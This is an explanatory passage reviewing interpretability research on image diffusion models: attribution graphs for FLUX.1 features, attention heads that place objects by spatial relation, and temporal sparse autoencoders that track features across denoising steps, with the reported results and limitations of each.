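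### Features that a word map cannot show

Some features shape an object without responding to its name. In the graph for "a baseball bat on a table", Mazur and colleagues found text features that respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove". Suppressing these features turned the bat into a plain stick in 87.5% of pictures. Suppressing the features for "baseball bat" did so in 27.1% and more often replaced or removed the object. The 87.5% figure depends on the judge, since the vision-language model still recognised many of the sticks as bats and put it at 37.5%.

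An attention map also cannot show negative connections, because its weights are all positive. One text feature that responds to "dog" appeared to inhibit cat features. On prompts for a dog, reversing this feature alone never produced a cat, and suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat in one of 36 pictures. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1% of pictures. The interventions differed in strength between these conditions, so the gain can't all be attributed to combining them.

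A graph's ranking should also identify features that don't matter. For a target that responds to reflections, Mazur and colleagues suppressed two features whose direct contribution was about 1% of the largest source's, and all 85 pictures stayed the same. Suppressing the largest source at the same strength removed or weakened the reflection in 44 of the 85, usually without damaging the water or mirror.

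Tracing can also narrow down where a failure occurs. FLUX.1 tends to draw a cat for "a room without a cat", even though text features for emptiness are active. Amplifying those features left the cat out of only 12.5% of pictures, compared with 8.75% with no intervention, whereas suppressing the text features for "cat" left it out of all 80. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but that it doesn't reach the image. However, the emptiness features might respond to words like "without" and "empty" but not represent that the cat is what should be missing, in which case the failure would be in the text stream.

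### How much a graph explains

Each graph explains the score of one feature at one step. An image depends on thousands of features across all steps, and DifFRACT has no procedure for combining their graphs to explain the whole image. It also stops after the first 16 blocks of FLUX.1, and the remaining 41 can change the traced feature's contribution or leave it unused.

Even for the one score, the graph gives only a partial explanation. For image features, named features account for 46% of the score on average, error nodes for 30% and input embeddings for 12%, while thresholds and pruning remove the rest. For text features, named features account for 84%. When a graph's largest source is an error node, its contributions may add up exactly but still explain little of the mechanism.

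To check the graphs, Mazur and colleagues removed single features from the original model and measured how other features' scores changed. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual change averaged 0.68 in graphs of image features and 0.55 in graphs of text features, which is good evidence that the graphs capture real dependencies. Attention and conditional mutual information predicted the effect of deleting a word far less well, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.34. That comparison somewhat favors the graphs, because predicting a nearby feature is easier than predicting a finished picture.

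Mazur and colleagues searched through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs to find their case studies. They kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test later succeeded. Their examples show what tracing can find, but they don't show how likely a trace is to explain a given puzzling image.

The largest limitation of these graphs is that they freeze the attention weights. A graph can show that information from "stop sign" reached a certain image position, but not why that position attended to those tokens. The weights are a large part of what needs explaining when we ask, for example, why an object ended up on the left.

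### Attention heads that place objects

Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, studied attention heads. They trained small diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 pictures of two coloured shapes, with captions such as "red square is above blue circle". Text can reach the image only through the models' separate cross-attention. One model received prompts encoded by T5. Another gave every token a fixed random vector plus a code for its place in the prompt, so no token contained information about its neighbours. Both learned to place the shapes correctly, the T5 model in 81% of pictures and the random-vector model in 84%.

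Averaging the attention between kinds of positions, for example from the area of the first shape to the relation word, gave one number per head and made it possible to search millions of attention maps. In the model with random vectors, a single head in an early layer stood out for the first shape. It was active from the first step, before any shape had formed.

The head's learned weights explain why. Wang and colleagues combined the position codes of the image, E_pos, with the vector v of a relation word:

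(W_q E_pos)ᵀ (W_k v)

W_q and W_k are the head's query and key projections. The head uses them to score every image position, and for "above" the scores rise smoothly towards the top of the image, marking where the first shape should go. A second head, two layers later, links each marked area to the word for its shape. It is most active from step 4 to step 8 of the 14 denoising steps.

Removing the first head's attention to relation words cut the share of correct relations from 67% to 33%. The scoring is lenient ("above" only requires the first shape to be clearly higher), and by a rough calculation random placement would score about 30%, so the model lost nearly all of this ability. Removing the second head's attention to the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%, and removing other heads had little effect in either test. Wang and colleagues also fed the first head's output,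 together with the position codes, straight into the second head. The second head then attended to "square" from the marked area, but hardly did so without the mark, which is direct evidence that it uses the first head's output.

In the T5 model, by contrast, hiding the relation word from the image made almost no difference, but hiding the second shape word lowered relation accuracy by 50%. T5 had mixed the relation into the vector for that shape. The same kind of mixing turns a pool beside a table into a pool table. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the average direction for "lower left" from the shape's vector and added three times the one for "lower right", the shapes moved accordingly and kept their form and colour. In this model, the map for "circle" would therefore include information about the layout, and a map for "above" would be of no use.

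This mixing also made the T5 model fragile. Inserting "the" before the second shape lowered its relation accuracy from 81% to 50%, and the first shape drifted to the left regardless of the prompt. The training captions never had "the" directly before a shape or its colour, so a model trained on ordinary captions would probably be less fragile. But the model with random vectors was trained on the same captions and was unaffected, and a third model that used CLIP was also stable, so narrow training can't be the whole reason.

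It is uncertain how far these circuits carry over to large models. Wang and colleagues tested PixArt-Sigma, a pre-trained model of the same design, and found usable accuracy for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects. On the best prompt, "A dog is on the left of a human", the relation word carried most of the spatial information and the nouns carried some. Three heads had weights that matched spatial gradients, but Wang and colleagues do not report removing them to test their effect.

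Mazur and colleagues found something similar in FLUX.1, which also uses T5. Its text features for "left" responded to the whole phrase "red house on the left", not only the location word. Amplifying the features for "right" and reversing those for "left" moved the red object to the right half in 85% of pictures. When they traced features, they found no clear spatial ones in the image stream. If FLUX.1 also places objects through gradients in its attention scores, a method that freezes attention would miss that step.

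### Following one feature over the steps

DifFRACT draws a separate graph for each denoising step and doesn't link the graphs. Sparse autoencoders trained separately for each step have a similar limit, because feature 12 at one step has no fixed relation to feature 12 at the next. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) trains one autoencoder on whole denoising runs, so that each feature can be followed from step to step.

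The obvious way to do this is to join the activations from all steps into one long list. But neighbouring steps are so alike that a linear formula predicts 67% of the variance from the step before. An autoencoder trained on the joined list spends most of its features on content that simply persists. Yeung and colleagues therefore keep the first activation a₀ and replace each later one with the part that the formula fails to predict:

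r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + b_i)

Suppose an activation is a single number that takes the values 10, 9, 12 and 10.8 over four steps, and the formula is "multiply by 0.9". The autoencoder receives 10, 0, 3.9 and 0. Something new entered at the third step, and only one entry records it, whereas in the original list it also raises the last value. Each feature's directions u_i in this new form translate back into ordinary activations by running the formula forwards:

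φ_i = W_i φ_{i−1} + u_i

Yeung and colleagues applied this to the cross-attention layer in the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.5's U-Net, at six points of a 50-step run. They trained 3,840 features on 50,000 generated pictures, and about 50 of the features are active for each image position over the whole run. Of these features, 64% had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between points, compared with 4% for an autoencoder trained on the joined list. This measure favours the new method because it uses the same linear formula as the training. With plain differences between points, the figures were 59% and 37%.

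The new features explain less of the variance in the original activations than the ordinary ones do (47% against 58%), and do better only on the unpredictable part (31% against 18%). The ordinary features are therefore better for studying what the network represents at a given step.

Reconstruction scores can't show whether the timing is right, so Yeung and colleagues tested it with changes whose timing they knew. For 290 pairs of prompts, such as one with a cat and one with a tiger, they switched from the first prompt to the second at one of four points. They then tried to recover the switch point by comparing the features with those from an unswitched run. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

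| Method of recovering the switch point | New features | Features from the joined list |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on all features | 45% | 31% |
| The same, ignoring the size of the change | 54% | 27% |
| Timing of the five features that changed most, no training | 60% | 25% |

The second row matters because early switches change the picture more, so a classifier could infer the time from the size of the change alone. The ordinary features carried little other information about timing, and in the last row they placed almost every switch at the first transition. To check the new features, Yeung and colleagues also used the second prompt from the start, and the method correctly placed 260 of the 290 changes at the first transition.

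Separate autoencoders for each step located the switch even better, at 63% with all features, because the active features alone identify the step. But they can't be used to track a feature from one step to the next. On DiT-XL/2, where the ImageNet class was switched at one of three points, five of the new features located the switch 62% of the time. A single dictionary that takes the step as an input, as DifFRACT's transcoders do, reached 54%.

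These results show when a change entered but tell us much less about what the change was. A classifier given five features could barely tell one kind of edit from another, scoring 0.51 where guessing scores 0.5. Yeung and colleagues studied one layer in each model, using one trained autoencoder per design. They did not establish whether the features that record a change also help cause it.
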